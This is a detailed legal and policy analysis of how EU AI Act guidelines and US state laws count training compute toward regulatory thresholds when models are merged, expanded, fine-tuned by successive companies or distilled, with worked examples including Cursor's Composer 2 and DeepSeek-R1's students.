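Publicly available weights do not seem to get special treatment. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public data, but paragraph 121 has no such exception for weights. If A were an open model and B's developer merged it into B, A's compute would count even though B's developer had paid for none of it. B's developer may also have to estimate A's compute from whatever A's developer has published.

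Calling models and merging them can be hard to tell apart. For example, a single file might contain A and B unchanged, plus a small trained network that sends each question to one of them. It behaves exactly like a program that calls two models, but its developer has arguably built existing weights into something new. Paragraph 121 probably shouldn't cover it, because A and B still work separately and neither has changed. That reasoning would no longer hold if the developer mixed their layers or trained them together.

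### Merged models under the US texts

None of the US laws has an equivalent of paragraph 121. In the US version of the example, A and B each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so a model merged from them would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total.

Biden's revoked executive order came closest to covering the merged model. It applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, which arguably includes this one. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would not have covered it, because merging finished models is not a training run.

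California's SB 53 is harder to apply. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Adding B's weights to A is surely a material modification of A, but it uses very little compute. B's 6 × 10^25 operations would count only if a court treated B's training as part of the modification or decided that the merged model had two original runs. A company that trained A and B in order to merge them would have trouble arguing that the merged model took only 6 × 10^25 operations.

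A company that merged two models from other developers would be much less likely to have duties under California's SB 53, because those duties depend on how much training compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. New York and Illinois have the same test, so in all three states a merged model could be built from models trained with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations without any developer having duties under these laws.

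California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have helped either, because its rules on modified copies applied only to models already above its threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out.

### Making a trained model larger

Model expansion also reuses weights, but it needs only one earlier model. The developer copies the parameters of a trained model into part of a larger network, adds new parameters and continues training. Because part of it is already trained, the larger network reaches a given level of performance sooner than a network of the same size trained from scratch.

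Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, depending on the technique. Suppose a developer wants a model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch.

| Saving from expansion | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 76% | 2.9 × 10^24 |

Any saving in their range would bring this model below the EU threshold. However, the range comes from experiments on models far smaller than A. One technique saved 45% for BERT-Base, an early language model, but only 22.5% for the medium version of GPT-2. Another technique saved 76% for DeiT-B, a model that classifies images, and 39% for BERT-Base. It is uncertain whether savings of this size would carry over to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

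Pistillo and Villalobos distinguish two ways in which expansion could undermine a threshold. In the first, the original training and the expansion are each below the threshold but together exceed it. For example, a developer might expand A with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. They expected the EU to count both amounts because the Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and paragraph 121 supports this reading because it covers existing weights used as a starting point. SB 53 should also count both if one company did all the training, because the extra training is a material modification of A.

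In the second case, the total really is below the threshold, but the model is as capable as one above it, so counting more carefully doesn't help. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold for expanded models, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States. They suggest 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, respectively, as a more cautious option that accounts for the largest savings.

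The proposal has an awkward result for models like A, which was trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the ordinary EU threshold but already above the proposed one for expanded models. If A's developer added a few new parameters and trained them with 10^22 FLOP, the expanded model would become subject to the presumption despite being almost identical to A. Expansion also isn't the only way to save compute. A better training method that halved the compute needed for every model would weaken the threshold just as much, and the more natural response would be to lower the threshold for all models.

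## Fine-tuning by one company after another

When a model's original developer keeps training it, the EU adds the new compute to the old. When a different company does the same training, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Several companies training a model one after another can therefore take it past 10^25 FLOP, and quite possibly none of them has to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap at 10^26 FLOP, because its duties depend on how much compute each company itself has used.

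### Training by the original provider

The European Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of one model's lifecycle. This includes training that others do on the provider's behalf and training after the model's release.

Suppose A's developer releases it after training it with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then trains it further in three updates of 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP each. The total rises to 7.9 × 10^24, then 9.8 × 10^24, then 1.17 × 10^25. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that A will pass the threshold, and it will probably learn this when it plans the third update. If it had planned all three updates from the start, it should have included them in the compute estimate it made before pre-training.

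The developer would have only a weak argument for excluding the compute used to update A on the grounds that A was already in use. Recital 111 covers methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", but each update takes place before the release of the version it produces, and the Commission tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

### When another company becomes the provider

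The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For A, a third is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train all its parameters on about 3.3 trillion more tokens.

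A modifier that becomes a provider has the ordinary duties only for its own changes. For example, it must document them and summarise the data it added. If the original was a systemic risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

The heavier duties can also apply when the original model was below the threshold. A company that added 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to A would be a provider, because that is 75% of A's original compute. The resulting model's total would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would have to notify.

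Some modifiers don't know the original compute and have no way to estimate it. For them the Commission replaces the test with fixed values.

| What the modifier knows | Limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original compute, or enough to estimate it | A third of that compute |
| Only that the original is a systemic risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25 |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23 |

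The last value is very strict for a model like A. A company that knows A took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train can add 2 × 10^24 FLOP before it passes the limit, while a company that can't find this out passes the limit after about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth as much. Companies that modify models therefore have a good reason to ask how much compute the original took.

The one-third test also uses a narrower definition of compute than the 10^25 threshold does. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Suppose a company spends 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP generating private training text and 1 × 10^24 training A on it. Only the training counts toward the one-third test, and it is 17% of A's compute, whereas the full 2.5 × 10^24 counts toward the 10^25 threshold and would be 42%.

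### Why the test is relative

The European Commission reasons that training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP for A, which has 100 billion parameters, and 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model a tenth of that size. If the smaller model was pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, as A was, each modification takes 10% of the model's original compute, and the Commission wants to treat the two equally.

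In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed an earlier version of the test, presuming that anyone who modified a model was a provider once they used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the model's size. A company fine-tuning A would have reached that threshold after training on 5 billion tokens.

The Commission chose a third because it expects that much training to change a model significantly. It also expects that such a modification will probably involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content, and says that the provider of a systemic risk model can't reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect the risk. It cites no experiments in support, and it expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

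### Three companies in a row

Suppose A's developer publishes the weights and three unrelated companies train A in turn. Each adds 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and passes the result to the next.

| | Compute received | Compute added | Added as a share of compute received | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 32% | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Second company | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 24% | 9.8 × 10^24 |
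| Third company | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 19% | 1.17 × 10^25 |

No company uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, although together the companies have added almost as much compute as A's developer used. For the second and third companies, the guidelines' term "original model" could mean either A or the model they received. The result here is the same under both readings, since 1.9 × 10^24 is less than a third of the compute used for either model.

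The first two companies' models are below the threshold. The third company's model is above it and so is presumed under Article 51 to have high-impact capabilities, but probably no one has to notify the Commission about it. The duty to notify falls on the model's provider, and by the indicative test the third company isn't one. A's developer doesn't have to notify the Commission either, because the three companies were not working on its behalf.

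The Commission could still argue that the third company is a provider. The one-third test is only an indication, and the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly. If the third company's training took the model from well behind the best systems to level with them, the Commission could call that a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk. But it would need evidence about the model, and no rule would have prompted anyone to send it.

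The name under which a model is released may also matter. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company that puts its own name on a general-purpose model should count as its provider, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, also treats release under the modifier's own name as an exception to the usual result. The Act's definition of a provider, which mentions the company's own name or trademark, gives the argument some support. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

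The April 2025 draft would have closed most of this gap. It had a one-third test for models already above the threshold and a separate condition for models below it. Under that condition, a modifier would have had the heavier duties if the original compute and its own added up to more than 10^25, provided it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model's systemic risks, because the model was below the threshold. The third company would have met this condition. The adopted guidelines omit the condition, which makes it harder to argue that passing 10^25 is by itself a significant change.

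If the third company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the model it received, the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22 applies. The company has used 57 times that much, so it becomes a provider with the ordinary duties. It might still not notify, because it doesn't know that the total is above 10^25.

### One outside company in three steps

If a single outside company carried out all three rounds, it would have added 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 95% of A's original compute. The rounds combined would make the company a provider, and it would have to notify because its model's total compute would be 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

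Orrick points out that the guidelines don't say whether a modifier's successive changes add up, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. Adding them seems right, because the Commission doesn't let a provider present each stage of development as a new model, and a modifier could otherwise stay below the threshold by restarting the count after every round. The same reasoning does not extend to three unrelated companies, since each knows and controls only its own changes.

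The guidelines also don't say who is responsible for changes too small to make the modifier a new provider. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for training it had no part in. The Act doesn't require modifiers to inform the original provider, so the firm recommends contracts that require them to report changes and allow audits. Such terms are harder to impose if A is an open model, because a licence that restricts modification too much is no longer "free and open-source" under the Act, and A's developer would then lose the exemptions for free and open-source models.

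Hacker and Holweg think it makes little sense to impose duties for a modification on a company that often won't know about it. Under Recital 109, a provider's obligations after a modification should be limited to that modification. "Provider" here could mean the original provider or whoever made the change, and they favour the second reading. Otherwise, they argue, an organisation could fine-tune a systemic risk model on hate speech and have no duty to reduce the resulting risk.

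### Many specialists from one base

Companies can also fine-tune the same model in parallel. Suppose A becomes the base for 20 specialists in fields such as law, medicine and chemistry, each trained with a further 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A program then sends each part of a job to the right specialist. Including A's original run, the training compute for each specialist is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total for all 20, counting A's original run once, is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

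| Who trains the 20 specialists | Share of A's compute | Total to compare with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated companies | 5% each | 6.3 × 10^24 for each specialist |
| One outside company | 5% each, or 100% together | 6.3 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 |
| A's own developer | The one-third test doesn't apply | 6.3 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 |

If the 20 companies are unrelated, none of them becomes a provider under the one-third test, every specialist is below the threshold, and the company that writes the program does no training.

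The case of A's own developer is much less clear, because the lifecycle rule may count against it. The European Commission's guidelines say that a provider's later work on a model does not create new models. Read literally, this makes all 20 specialists the same model as A, and the compute that contributed to that model's capabilities is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is probably the closest the guidelines come to adding up compute across several models.

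The developer would answer that the medical specialist learned nothing from the training of the legal one. No single set of weights took more than 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, and the presumption is supposed to identify models with unusual capabilities. This answer is good if customers buy the specialists separately, but less convincing if the developer sells all 20 as one product, since that product draws on all the training. Until the Commission clarifies the rule, a cautious developer would notify the Commission and contest the classification at the same time.

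For a single outside company, the issue is whether it has made 20 small modifications or one large one. If it has made one large modification, it has used as much compute as A's developer and is clearly a provider. The lifecycle rule could then apply to its specialists in the same way.

### Whose compute SB 53 adds

The enacted text of California's SB 53 provides that the compute for a frontier model "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

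In the US version of the chain, training A takes 6 × 10^25 operations and each of the three companies adds 1.9 × 10^25. Whether the third company's model is a frontier model depends on how one reads "the developer". If it means only the company whose model is in question, the total includes A's original run and the third company's training, but not the first two companies' training, and comes to 7.9 × 10^25.

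The better reading is that all of the computing power counts, for a total of 1.17 × 10^26. Because the sentence uses the word "include", its list need not be complete. It also doesn't require the earlier foundation model to be the developer's own. The main definition covers the computing power used to train the model, and the work of all four companies went into training it.

A company's duties depend on the compute it has used itself, not on the model's total. The third company has used 1.9 × 10^25, so it would most likely have a frontier model but no duties as a frontier developer. One could argue that the original run also counts toward the company's compute, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the way the act counts a model's compute, but that reading strains the words "the person has used".

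If one company trained A and carried out all three later rounds, it would have used 1.17 × 10^26 operations itself and would be a frontier developer under SB 53. Both SB 53 and the EU rules would therefore cover a company that did all the training, but probably neither would cover a chain of companies that each did part of it.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's lifecycle rule, so 20 specialists from one developer would most naturally count as 20 separate models, each with its own compute total. A narrow specialist might not count as a foundation model, because the act requires foundation models to be designed for generality of output.

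### SB 1047's separate threshold

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Below that, the result would have been a derivative of the original. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so fine-tuning that met the compute condition would usually have met the cost condition too.

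This threshold was a fixed number of operations. It would have been 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. Anyone modifying a very large model would therefore have become responsible for it after using much less compute than under the EU's test.

It would not have helped with the chain that starts from A, because A was not a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a smaller model apparently would not have counted, even if it took total training compute past 10^26 operations. The threshold in Biden's revoked executive order didn't mention fine-tuning, which left open whether it counted.

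### Where fine-tuning starts to matter

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rule for deciding when fine-tuning should count. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model. They don't want to count all fine-tuning, because it is usually a tiny share of a model's compute and very common. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

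Their figure comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues of how loss falls as pre-training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos take the random variation in loss to be about 1%, so a fall of about 2% is needed to be 95% confident of a real improvement. They then use an exponent of 0.15 to relate compute to loss. If x is the extra compute as a share of the original:

(1 + x)^−0.15 = 0.98, so x ≈ 0.144

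A 14.4% increase in training compute therefore lowers loss by 2%. They round this up to 15% and propose counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

The 14.4% figure is less reliable than its precision implies. It comes from a scaling law for pre-training on broad data, not from fine-tuning experiments. The calculation also applies the exponent to the total loss, but in Chinchilla's formula part of the loss is constant and only the rest shrinks with more compute. A 2% fall in total loss would therefore take much more than 14.4% extra compute.

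Small amounts of fine-tuning can matter a great deal for particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models, including the mathematics model Minerva, each fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original training compute. They also cite a report that one method drastically improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of that compute. The 15% figure is best taken as a reasonable place to stop counting, with no sharp change in abilities at that point.

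Their rule and the EU's third do different jobs.

| | Proposed 15% rule | EU one-third test |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether fine-tuning compute counts | Whether another company becomes the provider |
| Successive rounds | Added together | Not stated |
| Result for A and the three companies | All the training counts, total 1.17 × 10^25 | No new provider |

By the formula above, a third more compute lowers loss by about 4.2%, so the EU's threshold requires roughly twice the improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos consider detectable. The more useful difference is that their rule adds up successive rounds. If ten companies each trained A with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of its original compute, the rounds would together exceed 15% and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but no single company would come near the EU's one-third threshold.

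The 15% rule is sometimes more lenient than the EU's system. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 14% of that amount, the total is just under 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would count all of it and presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning would not count, and the model's total would stay at 9 × 10^24.

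Pistillo and Villalobos also leave open which company in a chain would have to report. They suggest a notification duty like the EU's once fine-tuning passes 15%, but a company that adds the last 1% may not know what the others did.

Any test based on compute will miss some dangerous changes. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes this criticism of the one-third test, noting that some modifications substantially change a model's behaviour and risks with little computation. Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for risks that the modification creates or makes worse. That would catch the model trained on hate speech, but it would also make the rule less predictable.

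### Cursor's Composer 2

A second company's training can far exceed the original developer's, as it did with Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pre-training on code-heavy data, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

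Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into Kimi K2.5, or about nine times the EU threshold of a third of the original model's compute. Even if only a fifth of Cursor's compute directly updated the parameters, it would still exceed the threshold. So if Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it should count as the provider.

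With a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute coming from its base, Kimi, the total is above 10^25 FLOP if Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Moonshot has described a model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then on about 15 trillion more, which gives roughly 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2's total would then be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

That would mean Cursor used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is surprisingly high, so the estimate should be treated with caution. Robinson gave only a rough share, and he may have counted compute differently from the Commission. If he compared Cursor's work only with Kimi's first 15.5 trillion tokens, his ratio would give a total of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still above the threshold, but an error in his estimate could easily mean the true total is below it.

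On these figures, Cursor would have to notify the European Commission, although Moonshot's own model is below the threshold. Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. The April 2025 draft guidelines gave this argument some support by listing a model that could only write code as one that might fall outside the rules. The Commission dropped that example from the final guidelines and stated that "text" includes code. Hacker and Holweg had criticised the draft on this point because software is used in everything from medical devices to finance. Cursor might do better to argue that Composer 2 doesn't match the most advanced models.

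Cursor's use of a hosting company is unlikely to change the result. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's training and inference platform under a commercial partnership. The Commission says control over the weights may help show who modified a model. But a company that has a model developed for it and sells it under its own name is also a provider.

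SB 53 would impose no duties here, because the total of 2.3 × 10^25 operations is below its threshold of 10^26. If every figure were ten times larger, Cursor itself would have used 1.8 × 10^26 operations and would be a frontier developer. If Cursor had supplied only a quarter of the larger total of 2.3 × 10^26, it would have used about 6 × 10^25 operations and would not be a frontier developer.

Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi. Particle.news reports that the base model became publicly known after a developer noticed an identifier in responses from Cursor's servers, and that co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission. Once a modifier counts as a provider, the EU's ordinary duties should require it to give such information to the AI Office on request. In a chain where every company stays below the one-third threshold, no company would have that duty for its own changes,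 and the last one might not know how many others had trained the model before it.

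## Whether a teacher model's compute counts in distillation

A developer can pass on a model's abilities without reusing its weights, by training a new model (the student) on the outputs of the old one (the teacher). The EU counts the compute that produced the outputs, unless the outputs are public, but not the compute that trained the teacher. A company can therefore use a teacher trained with five times the EU's compute threshold to make a student that stays well below it. New York passed a rule for such students in 2025 and repealed it in 2026. California's SB 53 doesn't mention them.

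### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher answers many questions, and the developer trains the student to predict the answers token by token, as it would with human writing. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the result.

A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher gives "car" 60% and "vehicle" 35%, the student learns that both words fit, which it couldn't learn from a text containing only "car".

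### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller models in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a training set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Roughly 600,000 are reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 samples cover tasks such as writing and translation, and many came from data DeepSeek had prepared for an earlier model.

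DeepSeek used this data to fine-tune existing open models as students, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, according to DeepSeek, these students outperformed the small models it tried training directly with reinforcement learning.

R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If later training made up about 20% of the total, as Erben and colleagues reported, R1's training took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute behind the 32-billion-parameter student is then roughly as follows.

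| Activity | FLOP | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 | Yes, because the student starts from Qwen's weights |
| Writing 4.3 billion tokens of training data | 3.2 × 10^20 | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Training the student on them two or three times | About 2 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Training R1 | About 4.1 × 10^24 | No |

Distillation gave Qwen strong reasoning abilities with less than a thousandth of the compute originally used to train it. This is far below the one-third threshold, so DeepSeek would not normally become the provider of the modified model.

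R1 appears to fall below the EU threshold. Even if its training compute counted toward the student, the student's total would be only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so this is not a case of a developer escaping the threshold. But it shows that a developer needs little compute to transfer an ability once a teacher exists.

Other developers soon did the same with R1 as the teacher, so they did not have to train one themselves. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, the OpenThoughts team and others fine-tuned small models on their own collections of mathematics and coding problems, using R1 solutions that had passed a check.

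### What the guidelines count

The European Commission's guidelines deal with the teacher's training and the teacher's outputs separately.

| Compute | Counted toward the student? | Wording in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | "including discarded data" |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | "it may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data" |
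| Training the teacher | No | "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" |

If a teacher model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten. DeepSeek would have to count the compute R1 used on wrong answers too. If it generated ten answers for each one it kept, the figure in the second row of the previous table would rise to 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still negligible.

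The annex makes an exception for compute used in failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. The exception applies only if the developer discards the whole dataset, so one who discards 90% of it must still count the compute used to generate all of it. This is consistent with the Commission's general rule because the student model is not trained on data from a failed experiment, even though the engineers learn something from it.

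DeepSeek's experience supports the exemption for public data. The company used only ordinary web pages and e-books to pre-train R1's base model, and says it did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could hardly have worked out which OpenAI models wrote them or how much compute that took.

The Commission doesn't explain why it excludes the teacher's training. One good reason is that a single teacher can have thousands of students. If the teacher's compute counted towards each student's total, a tiny model that sorts emails would be above 10^25 FLOP because a very large model had labelled its examples. A student's developer may also be unable to count the teacher's compute, having bought the outputs from a company that keeps that figure secret.

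The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The sensible reading is that when a model is its own teacher, its earlier training isn't counted twice. Read literally, the wording could exclude the pre-training of any model trained on its own earlier outputs, but that can't be right, because the annex also says that any compute directly contributing to a model's parameter updates should count.

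### A large teacher and a small student

Suppose a company has a teacher that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so 10 billion tokens take

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 0.04% of the EU threshold. Ten trillion tokens would take 4 × 10^24, or 40% of it.

The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, some from the teacher and the rest from other sources. This training takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

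| | 10 billion teacher tokens | 10 trillion teacher tokens | 10 trillion kept out of 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Writing private data | 4 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| **Counted total** | **2.7 × 10^24** | **6.7 × 10^24** | **1.07 × 10^25** |
| Total with the teacher's training | 5.3 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 |

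If the teacher's training compute counted, the student would be far above the threshold in every column. Under the guidelines, the student exceeds the threshold only if the company generates more than about 18 trillion tokens with the teacher. A company that needs 10 trillion good tokens would have to generate that many if it discarded about 45% of the teacher's output.

If the data were public, the counted total would be 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in all three columns. Read literally, the exemption would let the company subtract 8 × 10^24 FLOP from the student's total by publishing its own 20 trillion tokens. The Commission could object that the reason for the exemption doesn't apply, since the company knows exactly which data it generated. Avoiding the threshold this way would also mean giving competitors a valuable dataset.

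The guidelines are less clear about training on the teacher's probabilities. The company can record these by running the teacher over existing text, without generating new text. Doing this for all 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the student's total to 8.7 × 10^24. This compute doesn't train the teacher, so the exclusion for parent models doesn't cover it. It should count under the general rule because it contributes to the student's capabilities.

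Models A, B and C could also serve as teachers. A student with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of their private text, would have a counted total of 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A model merged from all three would have 1.8 × 10^25, about 70 times as much. The merged model might well be more capable, but the gap in counted compute comes mostly from treating weights and outputs differently.

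### A law firm's conflicting summary

DLA Piper's summary of the guidelines states that distilled and quantised versions of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". This appears to contradict the annex, but the firm is discussing the 10^23 FLOP test for whether a model is general-purpose, not the systemic risk threshold.

Training the student of A, B and C took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The narrower count for models without systemic risk includes only updates to the model's own parameters, so the student is below 10^23 FLOP by that count. On DLA Piper's reading, the student's total would also include its teachers' compute and be well above 10^23 FLOP.

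The annex is the better authority, and it doesn't support the firm on distillation. Its exclusion for parent models belongs to the rules for cumulative compute, so strictly it applies only to the 10^25 threshold. But the narrower count used at 10^23 gives the same answer, because training A updated A's parameters, not the student's.

DLA Piper is right about quantisation, which stores a model's existing weights at lower numerical precision. Those weights come from the original training run, so its compute counts. The teacher's training compute also counts when a developer makes a student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest. The firm's conclusion may sometimes be right for ordinary distillation too, because the 10^23 test is only an indication, and a student with less compute can be a general-purpose model if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

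### When one company trains both models

If the same company provides the teacher and the student, the lifecycle rule can also cover the student. The European Commission chose a broad sense of "model" partly with distillation in mind. If the student is a later stage of a teacher that is a systemic risk model, it is part of that model regardless of its own compute.

This argument is good when the student starts from the teacher's weights, but in that case the rule on combining and reusing weights already includes the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The argument is much weaker for the 30-billion-parameter student in the example, because that student had its own large pre-training run, on 15 trillion tokens, and such a run begins a new lifecycle. Treating this student as the same model as its teacher would also make the exclusion for parent models almost useless to any company that distils its own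 models, and nothing in the annex limits the exclusion to other companies' teachers.

An earlier draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance, took a different approach. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the draft's category of "safely derived models". A provider would not have had to repeat the Code's safety measures for a model it distilled from a systemic risk model, as long as three conditions held:

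- the original had been through the full risk process and was on the market;
- the new model scored no higher than the original on leading tests of general capability;
- the provider could foresee no new systemic risks.

The category suggests that its drafters expected some distilled models to be systemic risk models. It doesn't show how those models would qualify, since a large student could exceed 10^25 FLOP through its own training alone.

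The draft's approach would at least have connected the student's treatment to an assessment of the teacher, which the compute rules don't require. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only a distilled student below it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so the developer could argue that the teacher never comes under the rules. If the student also counts as a separate model, neither has to go through the tests for systemic risk models. The Commission could still designate the student based on its capabilities, but would first have to notice the model.

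SB 53 covers an unreleased teacher model better, because a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. A large frontier developer's assessments of risks from internal use should also cover using the teacher to produce training data. The developer would still not need a transparency report for a student model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

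### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, was the only one of these laws to count some distilled models as frontier models because of their teachers. In the New York State Senate's text of that version, a model also counted as a frontier model if it was produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model that met the act's ordinary tests for compute and cost, and if the new model cost more than $5 million in compute to produce.

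An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". JD Supra's summary of the act as signed gives much the same definition. The teacher model could belong to another company, so a firm that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations could have fallen under the act by distilling someone else's.

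The $5 million floor excluded small students. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million paid for about 7 × 10^24 operations. The 30-billion-parameter student would have cost about $1.9 million to train, so the clause would not have applied even if the student's teacher had taken 5 × 10^26 operations. Including the cost of generating 10 trillion tokens would have raised the figure to $4.7 million, still just below the floor. A student that took 2.7 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $19 million and would have been covered.

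The clause had other limits:

- **Sub-threshold teachers.** A student of the US versions of A, B and C would have been outside it, because each teacher took only 6 × 10^25 operations.
- **Second-generation students.** The teacher had to meet the ordinary tests itself, so a developer could have distilled a covered student again and produced a model outside the clause.
- **Capabilities.** Someone would have had to decide whether the student's capabilities were similar enough to the teacher's. A student that matched its teacher in mathematics but not in general knowledge would have been a hard case.

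The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with one that has no distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms the removal.

New York's new definition, like California's, counts compute used for "material modifications" of an earlier foundation model. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and produces a student with different weights. This weakens the argument that distillation materially modifies the teacher, which would make the teacher's original training compute count. The argument is weaker still in New York, because the legislature removed its express rule for distilled models. That repeal is weaker evidence for how to read California's SB 53, which a different legislature wrote.

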